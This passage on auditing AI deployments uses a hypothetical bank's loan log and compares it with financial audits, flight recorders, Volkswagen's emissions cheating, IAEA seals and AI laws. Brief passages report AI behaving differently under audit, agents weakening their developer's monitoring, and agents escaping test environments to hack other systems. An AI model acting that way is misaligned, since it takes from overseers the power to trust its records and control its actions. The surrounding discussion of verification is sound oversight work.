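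The same reasoning applies to the loan log. If the auditor picks 300 entries and writes to those applicants, the replies can reveal invented applications or altered outcomes. But even writing to all 100,000 people in the log would not reveal the 400 applicants it omits. To find them, the auditor has to start with applicants' decision letters and look for each decision in the log.

The FRC warns that direct electronic access can have the same gap. A software link to a bank may show that a balance is accurate without showing that the records are complete. As one remedy for cash, the PCAOB suggests that auditors consider asking the same bank about its other dealings with the company, such as loans and guarantees. Similarly, an auditor with live access to the loan log could ask the bank's model supplier what other models the bank uses.

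### How many letters the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor collects decision letters directly from randomly chosen applicants. If a share *p* of all decisions is missing from the log, the chance that *n* letters reveal at least one missing decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% are missing, 299 letters give a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^299) of reaching at least one of them. If 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs about 2,995 letters for the same chance. The 400 omitted applicants from the earlier example are about 0.4% of the 100,400 people who applied.

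| Share of decisions missing | Letters needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 299 letters find a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.4% (the 400 applicants) | 751 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

Dividing 3 by the missing share gives a quick approximation. The number of applications barely affects the answer, so 299 letters would work about as well for a lender with 10 million applicants. The formula slightly overstates the number of letters needed for a small lender, because the auditor never picks the same applicant twice. If 0.1% of 100,000 decisions were missing, about 2,950 letters would be enough.

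If a bank's log were missing 1% of its decisions, there would be only a 5% chance that all 299 letters would match it. A full match therefore rarely happens with a gap that large, but it does not make the log 95% likely to be complete. Suppose again that 90% of operators comply. If every non-compliant bank leaves out 1% of decisions, *f* is 0.05 and a good report is correct 99% of the time. If each leaves out only 0.1%, *f* is 0.74 and a good report is correct 92% of the time, only slightly above the 90% a relying party would have assumed without a report. Before choosing a sample size, the auditor therefore has to decide how small a gap would matter.

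The auditor also has to receive the 299 letters. If 40% of applicants reply, the auditor has to write to about 750. The people missing from the log may also be less likely to reply, perhaps because they have moved or given up on the bank. Suppose 1% of decisions are missing from the log, and 20% of those applicants reply, compared with 40% of the others. Missing decisions then make up only 0.5% of the replies. An auditor who receives 299 letters has a 78% chance of finding a missing decision, and needs 595 for a 95% chance.

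The PCAOB lets financial auditors skip further work on unanswered requests only if counting every one of those items as completely wrong would not change the audit's outcome. By that standard, an auditor of an AI system who wrote to 400 applicants and heard from 299 could not ignore the other 101. If all 101 were counted as missing from the log, about a quarter of the 400 decisions would be missing, so the auditor would have to trace those decisions some other way.

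A letter with no matching entry needs investigation too. The applicant may have miscopied a reference number or, less likely, forged the letter. If the letter is genuine, though, the log is incomplete.

The hardest part is getting a list of applicants to sample from, because the list has to come from somewhere other than the bank. If the bank supplies it, the bank can leave out the same 400 people, and every letter will match its records no matter how many the auditor collects.

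### Who holds records of an AI deployment

A credit bureau, which keeps people's borrowing histories and sells reports on them to lenders, could supply a list of applicants if the bank checks every applicant's credit history. Other outside parties hold different evidence.

| Who holds the record | What they could confirm | What they would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | That they applied, what they told the bank and what it decided | Which model decided, and why |
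| Credit bureaus | That the bank checked a person's file on a certain date | What the bank decided |
| Cloud hosts | How much computing the bank used, and when | Which loan decisions the computing produced |
| Model suppliers that run the model for the bank | How many requests the bank sent, and to which version of the model | What the bank did with the answers |

Comparing totals takes less work than collecting letters, but it is less precise. Suppose the credit bureau counts 102,400 checks and the log has 100,000 entries. The extra 2,400 checks might include 400 applicants omitted from the log, or the bank might have checked 2,400 people twice. The auditor can find out by matching the two lists person by person. The auditor can also use the model supplier's bill to test the claim that the audited model decides every application. If the supplier billed for only 60,000 requests, the bank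 has to explain how it decided the other 40,000 applications.

These records are mostly weaker evidence than a bank's confirmation of a cash balance. A company and its bank both record the balance because either could lose money if it were wrong. Few outsiders have a similar reason to record why a lender refused an application. The refusal letter may give a reason, but the lender wrote it. Outside confirmation can therefore show that a decision was made and what it was, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the decision followed the lending rules. The exception is a rule that anyone can check, such as a minimum income, because the auditor can ask applicants for their payslips and see whether any who were refused for low income earned enough.

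Some of these outsiders also depend on the bank for business. Its credit bureaus, cloud host and model supplier may hesitate to embarrass a customer, and so may an auditor whose fee the bank pays. Some large cloud companies have also invested in the AI developers whose models they host. Applicants can be biased too, since someone the bank refused may have a grievance. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to consider what they know about a confirming party's motives and objectivity, and to find other evidence if nobody suitable exists. The auditor can reduce the risk of bias by comparing sources with different interests, because a cloud host and a disgruntled applicant are unlikely to give the same false answer.

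When an AI company uses a model only for its own internal work, there may be no applicants, customers or suppliers for an auditor to ask. Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors need this access because much of the evidence exists nowhere else. In the accountants' ranking, however, access improves how auditors obtain the evidence but not its source, which is still the company. An auditor can still miss a fraud, as Price Waterhouse did during the 14 years it audited Coster's businesses.

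If no outsider has a record of the decisions, the operator can start giving outsiders a record of each new one. For example, the bank could send each applicant a proof that the decision on their application is in the log.

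## How safety-critical engineering measures for itself

Financial auditors can often find a second record of a transaction because two parties took part in it. Accident investigators and nuclear inspectors usually can't, because nobody outside a cockpit or a fuel store records what happens inside it. Regulators in these industries therefore either require an instrument where the event will happen and restrict what the operator can do to it, or measure with an instrument of their own.

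### Flight recorders

A large airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for sounds in the cockpit. The US regulation *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR) lists 91 quantities for the data recorder, including airspeed, altitude, engine thrust and whether the autopilot is on. Airliners built since August 2002 must record the first 88, and newer Boeing 737s must record all 91.

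The list includes both commands and their effects. For example, the recorder stores the pilot's pitch input and the position of the surface that pitches the aircraft, so an investigator can distinguish a pilot's mistake from a surface that moved without a command. The regulation also requires a check of how the stored values correspond to the real ones, because a working recorder can still store wrong readings. Recording runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the latest 25 hours of data.

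The recorder's case protects the data mainly from the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, says in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that the case can survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a fire at 1,100°C for 30 minutes and the pressure 20,000 feet under water. After a UPS cargo plane crashed and burned in November 2025, the NTSB recovered two hours and four minutes of good-quality audio from the plane's voice recorder, including the last 25 seconds of the flight, Tom's Hardware reported.

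The recorder is physically better protected against fire than against the airline, which owns the aircraft, maintains the recorder, and is responsible under the regulation for removing it and keeping the data after an accident. The main safeguard against the airline is that NTSB investigators extract the data, at the agency's own headquarters. A committee then transcribes the voice recording. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the US aviation regulator), the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Several of them could share the blame for the accident, so each has a reason to object if another tries to slant the transcript. The committee times events using the FAA's air traffic control tapes, which the airline never held.

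Cockpit voice recorders have often overwritten evidence by continuing to run after an incident. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody pulled its circuit breaker after the landing, so it overwrote the whole flight, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. In 2017 an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and the recording of the approach was gone before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was.

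The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders overwrote their audio, and at least 14 later investigations that had the same problem. The rule raises the minimum recording time for new aircraft from 2 hours to 25. The FAA estimates that the longer recorder costs at most about $5,209 more.

Recorders can also stop too early. When a Jeju Air flight crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board, both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes before impact, according to CBS News' *Black box from South Korea plane crash did not record final 4*. Newer designs include a battery that can keep the voice recorder running if the aircraft loses power. Other evidence is never recorded. NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* has called for cockpit video, but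 the FAA has not required it, citing privacy, security and cost.

The equivalent for the bank would be a recorder that runs whenever the model makes a decision. The law would specify what it records, and someone other than the bank would read the records. To cover both commands and effects, it would record the application as the model received it, the model's output, and the decision the bank sent to the applicant. The last two could differ because later software could turn an approval into a refusal. Loan files are private, but cockpit recorders also capture private conversations. US law forbids the NTSB to release the cockpit audio, and the public sees only a transcript of the relevant parts.

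Software logs modelled on flight recorders also need to go back much further than 25 hours. People notice a plane crash at once, but a rejected applicant may complain months later. If the bank kept only the last 30 days of decisions, its log would hold about 8,200 of the year's 100,000, and a refusal from six months ago would be gone.

### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

Car makers know the official emissions test in advance. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, which its software can recognise. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only while it lasted. Road testing protects the measurement from the manufacturer because the tester chooses the route and brings the instrument.

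The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test European-brand diesels on American roads. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387, although the team had proposed $193,662 with several options. West Virginia University (2019) acknowledged that serendipity "played a major role".

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars on five routes in California. One route followed a highway, one climbed towards a mountain, and three were in city centres. A portable instrument in each car measured nitrogen oxides (NOx). The report does not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

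| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in the laboratory, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 | About 0.5 |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 | About 0.4 |
| Vehicle C | 1 or less, but about 10 on the hills | Not tested |

The researchers also drove Vehicle B for nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. The car might therefore have passed a short test on a flat highway.

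The same two Volkswagens had met the limit in the official laboratory test, which made the road results harder to dismiss. The team had also scanned the cars for faults, found none, and compared the portable instrument with the laboratory's equipment. Even so, exhaust readings could not show what the software was doing, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after California's regulator, which had legal powers the outside team lacked, took up the investigation.

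Manufacturers can object that a laboratory limit does not apply on the road. Fiat Chrysler did so when the same university tested its diesels. In a statement published by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company questioned which road results could be compared with official laboratory procedures, and said that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the work. The objection about laboratory limits is weak when a car emits 35 times the limit, but it would be hard to answer if a car emitted 1.5 times the limit on a steep road.

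The European Union responded by setting a limit for emissions on the road. Its Real Driving Emissions test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later, alongside the laboratory test. The car carries a portable measuring instrument on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, divided about equally between town, country and motorway driving. Traffic and weather vary, so the car's software has no fixed sequence of speeds to recognise. At first the rules allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU has since cut this in stages to 1.1 times the laboratory limit. Manufacturers still arrange the tests that new models need for approval, but authorities and accredited independent laboratories can test cars already in use.

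Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning that AI software could also behave differently under audit. The equivalent of a road test is to send the bank applications through the website its customers use and keep the replies. This would take far more than three applications, because a loan decision is only a yes or no, whereas a car's exhaust gives a continuous reading that the tester can compare with a limit. One refusal reveals little about how the bank treats similar people.

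### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares what it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. Because the inspectors only visit, while the plant operator's staff are in the building every day, the inspectors have to protect their evidence from the operator. They also have to protect it from the country's government, which may be working with the operator.

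The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes how inspectors look for different kinds of loss. They count items, such as fuel assemblies, to check whether any are missing. They weigh items or measure their radiation, to within a few per cent, to check whether someone has removed part of the contents. They send samples to laboratories, which can usually measure to within 1%, to detect small removals over a long period.

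Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent it. The IAEA's standard metal seal has random scratches and smears of solder inside its cap. Staff record these markings before use, compare them when the seal is returned, and never use a seal twice, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. The agency verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021 and has been looking for a replacement that inspectors can check on site, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Inspectors also have to examine the wire and the container, because someone could drill through the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

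One type of electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records every opening. If someone breaks into its housing, the seal deletes its cryptographic keys, so the intruder cannot use it to send genuine-looking data. Cameras take pictures often enough to capture any moving item at least twice, which shows the direction it went. By the IAEA's count, there are more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. Where material is hard to reach, inspectors often use two devices of different types, so that the same trick or breakdown cannot defeat both.

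The operator could still tamper with the data after they leave the instrument, so the IAEA requires evidence that the data came from the right instrument, that nobody changed them on the way, and that they date from the stated time. Instruments sign their data cryptographically, which exposes later changes. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp. Without one, an operator could empty a store and resend old, correctly signed pictures that show it full. Newer cameras keep their sensitive parts in a sealed core, and technicians from outside the agency can replace other components without compromising the data.

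With these protections, inspectors can use equipment that belongs to the operator. They do this with a system of 142 neutron detectors in a plutonium plant, taking extra measures to authenticate its readings. The IAEA may also hide readings from the operator. An operator who knew the readings and the instrument's margin of error could remove a little material each time and adjust its declarations to stay within that margin. For the same reason, an AI auditor should not tell the bank what size of gap in the log its sample could miss.

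Seals and cameras protect only the places where inspectors install them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large enrichment programme that inspectors missed because they were checking the material it had declared. In 1992, the IAEA analysed plutonium samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In the mid-1990s the agency added environmental sampling, which can reveal undeclared work from minute traces of nuclear material. Similarly, the bank could run a second decision system that the auditor does not know about, but that system would leave traces in the letters applicants receive and the checks recorded in a credit bureau's files.

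In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how countries could check one another's AI data centres. One of their schemes would install specialised verification hardware in each data centre and analyse confidential data in a separate data centre that all parties had verified. They judge that countries cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, partly because countries would not accept detailed checks on them.

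Verification hardware does not have to reveal everything it measures. At some enrichment plants, a monitor gives the IAEA only a yes-or-no answer about whether the uranium is still at a low enrichment. A sealed device on the bank's server could confirm that the approved model was loaded without revealing the model. It would cover only the server it was attached to, just as a nuclear seal covers only the item it is attached to.

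### Degrees of independence in certification

Even if the evidence is protected, the people who judge it may have an interest in the result. To guard against this, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, defines three degrees of independence for assessors. An independent person is not responsible for the work under assessment, an independent department is separate from the departments that are responsible, and an independent organisation also has separate management and resources. The minimum degree required depends partly on the system's safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 and limits how often the system may fail dangerously.

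| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person |
| 2 | Person, or department in harder cases |
| 3 | Department, or organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | Organisation |

The harder cases include novel or complex designs and developers with little experience of similar work, so many AI systems would qualify. But the standard lets a large firm use an internal body as the "independent organisation" if its management and resources are separate from the developers'.

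The Boeing 737 MAX shows how internal checking can fail. The FAA delegates some aircraft certification work to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress, as Good Morning America explained. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, therefore checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, contrary to an FAA requirement. On each of two flights less than five months apart, a single sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not stop MCAS from forcing the aircraft down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*).

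The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says the committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority also documented cases in which authorised representatives had failed to pass on safety information. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation but did not tell the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. An AI company's internal safety team could likewise find a real problem that the regulator never hears about, if the team reports only to the company's managers.

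Delegation also has defenders, including a special committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary, which judged the system effective in January 2020. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than most outsiders could, and a regulator would have to hire many more specialists to do the checking itself. These are reasons to keep using the engineers' knowledge, but not to let Boeing control whether a concern reaches the FAA. An authorised representative could report directly to the regulator while still working for the company.

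Outside regulators can miss problems too, as the Alaska Airlines accident showed. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that Boeing workers had opened the door plug to allow a repair to nearby rivets, and that someone had closed it without the four bolts that secure it. Nobody created the removal record that Boeing's procedure required, which would have called for a quality inspection. Boeing had struggled to follow this procedure for at least ten years, but the FAA's audits and record systems were too weak to identify the repeated failures. The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "has fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing".

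The investigators could manage without the missing record because they had the recovered plug, and Boeing had a photograph of it closed without the bolts. An improper refusal that is missing from the bank's log may leave no physical trace. An auditor from a separate organisation has less reason to overlook a breach, but could not find that refusal from the log alone.

### How well the comparison holds for AI

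Instruments can measure physical quantities in aircraft, cars and reactors, and many of those quantities have agreed limits. Thompson and colleagues could compare exhaust emissions with a regulatory limit, but an auditor who sends test applications to the bank has no numerical limit for judging whether it meets a duty to treat applicants fairly.

AI systems also change more often than cars do. If the bank updates its model every week, a test of one version covers about 1,900 of the year's 100,000 decisions. The auditor would have to repeat the test after each update or show that the update did not change the model's behaviour, and the log would need to record which version made each decision.

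The comparison with nuclear material is also imperfect because models can be copied. Inspectors can detect that plutonium has been removed from a store by weighing what is left, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, and the copy can run on another server without disturbing any seal on the first. Power use and chip purchases can reveal large data centres, but a loan model may need so little computing that nobody outside the bank would notice a second copy.

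These differences matter less for recorders and seals than for emissions tests, because a recorder does not depend on an agreed standard. The flight recorder regulation sets no limit on how steeply a pilot may climb; the recorder stores the pitch angle, and investigators decide later whether the pilot, the aircraft or the rules were at fault. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX, but after its two crashes, the recorded false sensor readings and repeated nose-down movements helped investigators find what certification had missed. Similarly, if a court ruled in three years that one of the bank's lending rules was unlawful, a protected loan log could show which applicants the bank had refused under that rule, even though everyone had considered it lawful when the bank applied it.

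This works only if the record contains the information needed to answer later questions. If the log held only each applicant's name and outcome, the court could not tell which rule had led to a refusal, however well the log was protected against changes. Somebody has to choose what to record before anyone knows what will go wrong. In aviation the regulator chooses, so an airline cannot leave out the readings most likely to embarrass it.

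## What the law requires operators to record and lets outsiders check

AI laws let the companies that build and run the systems decide most of what to record, whereas aviation regulators decide what a flight recorder stores. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and will require logs from systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers, and New York City already requires audits of hiring software. California and Virginia have passed laws about auditors, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House.

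None of these regimes explicitly requires a tamper-evident log.

| Regime | What must companies record? | Who holds it? | Must it be tamper-evident? | Who may inspect it? | May the inspector gather evidence elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | Operator and developer | No | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | Yes, from complaints and from other firms that supply the system |
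| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How the developer trained and tested the model | Developer | No | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Yes, by testing the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents, audit report | Developer | No | The auditor; the state and the public get redacted reports | The Act is silent |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; Virginia HB 797 | Nothing about AI systems; these laws concern auditors | No one | No | No one | No provision |
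| White House accord | The dated commitments mention no records | Each company | No | An auditor that the company hires | The dated commitments are silent |
| New York City Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity | Employer or its supplier; the public gets a summary | No | The auditor and the city | The law is silent |

### The EU's logging duty

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. These are roughly the developer and the operator, and a bank that builds its own lending model is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text as the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically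 throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires the log to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for lending systems. A bank could therefore argue that its log complies even if it omits the model's version or the rule behind each refusal, although technical standards may later be more specific.

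Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could still read how a model was supposed to behave long after the company had deleted the logs.

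### Why a compliant log may prove little

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A bank employee with access to the log is not an unauthorised third party, and neither is the AI system itself, which might interfere with its own records much as OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring.

The Act relies on fines to discourage false records. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum for misleading information as €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, 1% is €10 million. If the regulator detected only one in 50 deletions from the log, each deletion would cost the bank €200,000 on average, even if the regulator always imposed the maximum. If the log exposed every deletion, the average cost would rise to €10 million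 with no change in the law on fines.

A duty to keep logs is therefore much weaker than a duty to keep logs that outsiders can verify. The bank could comply with Articles 12, 19 and 26 while choosing what each entry contains and holding the only copy, and an outsider could not tell whether anyone had edited the log. For the log to count as evidence against the bank, someone other than the bank would have to specify its contents and hold fingerprints that reveal later changes. The regulator would also need a separate count of applications, because fingerprints cannot reveal decisions that were never logged.

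### Self-assessment and the regulator's access

Before a high-risk system goes into use, someone has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets providers of credit-scoring systems do this themselves, as it does for most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes education and employment. Providers of biometric systems can also assess their own systems if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

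The bank must also assess how its lending system could affect people's fundamental rights, and give the regulator the results. The assessment covers who the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong and what the bank would do about it. The bank does this before it first uses the system, so the results are the bank's forecast, not a record of how the system treated applicants.

A provider must hand over the logs it controls if a regulator makes a reasoned request. Article 74 also gives regulators full access to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A regulator could find a hidden rule in the source code of the bank's software, but could not tell from the code whether the bank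 used that version in March.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has similar powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the July changes, lets the Office's inspectors enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files during an inspection. Copying records avoids a dispute like the one over Cruise's video, when nobody could later establish what officials had seen. The Office can also order a company to retain data and can appoint outside auditors.

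An order to retain data protects only data that still exists. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A company that keeps its logs for only the minimum period could lawfully delete the evidence four and a half years before the deadline for a fine.

### Later dates and an exemption

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on its high-risk list, including lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It said that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

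A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. If the bank puts its model into use in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it. If the bank updates the model every week, whether the rules apply could depend on how much one update changed the design, and only the bank would have a detailed record of the updates.

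### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model if the information it has from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

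The Commission can therefore produce its own evidence by testing the model, which makes this power more useful for external verification than a right to read logs. But the developer still provides the access, so the Commission needs a way to confirm that it is testing the model the public uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be among the first companies to face these powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission may have to settle whether it has jurisdiction before it examines the incidents.

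### What a regulator could check at the bank

If the high-risk rules already applied to the bank, its regulator would be the national financial supervisor, because the AI Office does not supervise financial institutions' own lending systems. The supervisor could demand the log and inspect the premises, but without the bank's help it could not fully confirm any of the bank's three claims. It might disprove some of them.

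The first claim is that the model the auditor examined decides every application. If the bank built and runs the model, only the bank knows which version it used. If a separate supplier runs the model, the supplier is probably the provider, and the regulator can request the supplier's logs directly. Those logs would confirm, from outside the bank, how many requests the bank sent and which version answered them. But if the bank sells the service under its own name, Article 25 can make the bank the provider in the supplier's place. The bank would then have to give the regulator the logs, but only those it controls.

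The second claim, that the log is complete, is the easiest to disprove. The Act requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system. As Eduverse notes, applicants can complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision. If an applicant who complains has a genuine refusal letter and the log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete. To discover this, the regulator would have to look for the entry as well as judge whether the refusal was fair.

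How well this works depends on how many people complain. Suppose each of the 400 applicants missing from the log has a 1% chance of complaining, independently of the others. The chance that at least one complains is then 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%. If each has only a 0.1% chance of complaining, that falls to 33%. Even if the log includes every complainant's decision, other decisions may be missing.

The third claim is that the decisions follow the lending rules. The regulator could check complainants' payslips against a minimum income if it already had the version of the rules in force at the time. It could also send test applications. EU law on product safety checks lets authorities obtain samples under a false identity, but it is unclear whether a loan application counts as a sample. To check rules that require judgement, such as fair treatment, the regulator would need many more cases than a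 few complaints could supply.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on similar companies but had not required audits.

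From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The audit would not cover a lending model that treated applicants unfairly, even if one of these developers had built it.

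The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Without copies, the auditor cannot easily compare this year's version of a document with last year's.

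The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other or agreeing on a fee that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may affect the auditor's independence. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest and describe the information they reviewed, so a careful reader could see how much of the evidence came from the developer.

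Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe what it removed and why. The state agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to a version with permitted redactions. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. A relying party therefore gets the auditor's findings through the audited developer.

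The Act does not specify whether auditors may question customers, cloud hosts or other outsiders. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing include confirming information with outside parties. But a developer's confidentiality terms could make it hard for an auditor to ask outsiders about anything the auditor had read. Other parts of the Act create some independent evidence. The public can report serious safety incidents to the state, and developers may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents for reporting violations.

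The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law may change before the first audit. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says the audit requirement may make the Act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other states' AI safety laws. Developers will be able to comply by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits that are at least roughly as strict.

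### Laws about auditors and a voluntary accord

California and Virginia have enacted laws on third-party AI auditing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027. As the group describes them, none of these laws requires a company to have an audit.

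A register of auditors could exclude incompetent ones, but it could also reduce outside scrutiny if the state defined "audit" broadly. A researcher might then have to register before sending test applications to a bank and publishing the results.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

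The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet seen any evidence. But the accord starts a year before the first Illinois audits, so it could give companies and auditors practice.

### How New York City's audit law has worked

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool will be used. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers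 must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

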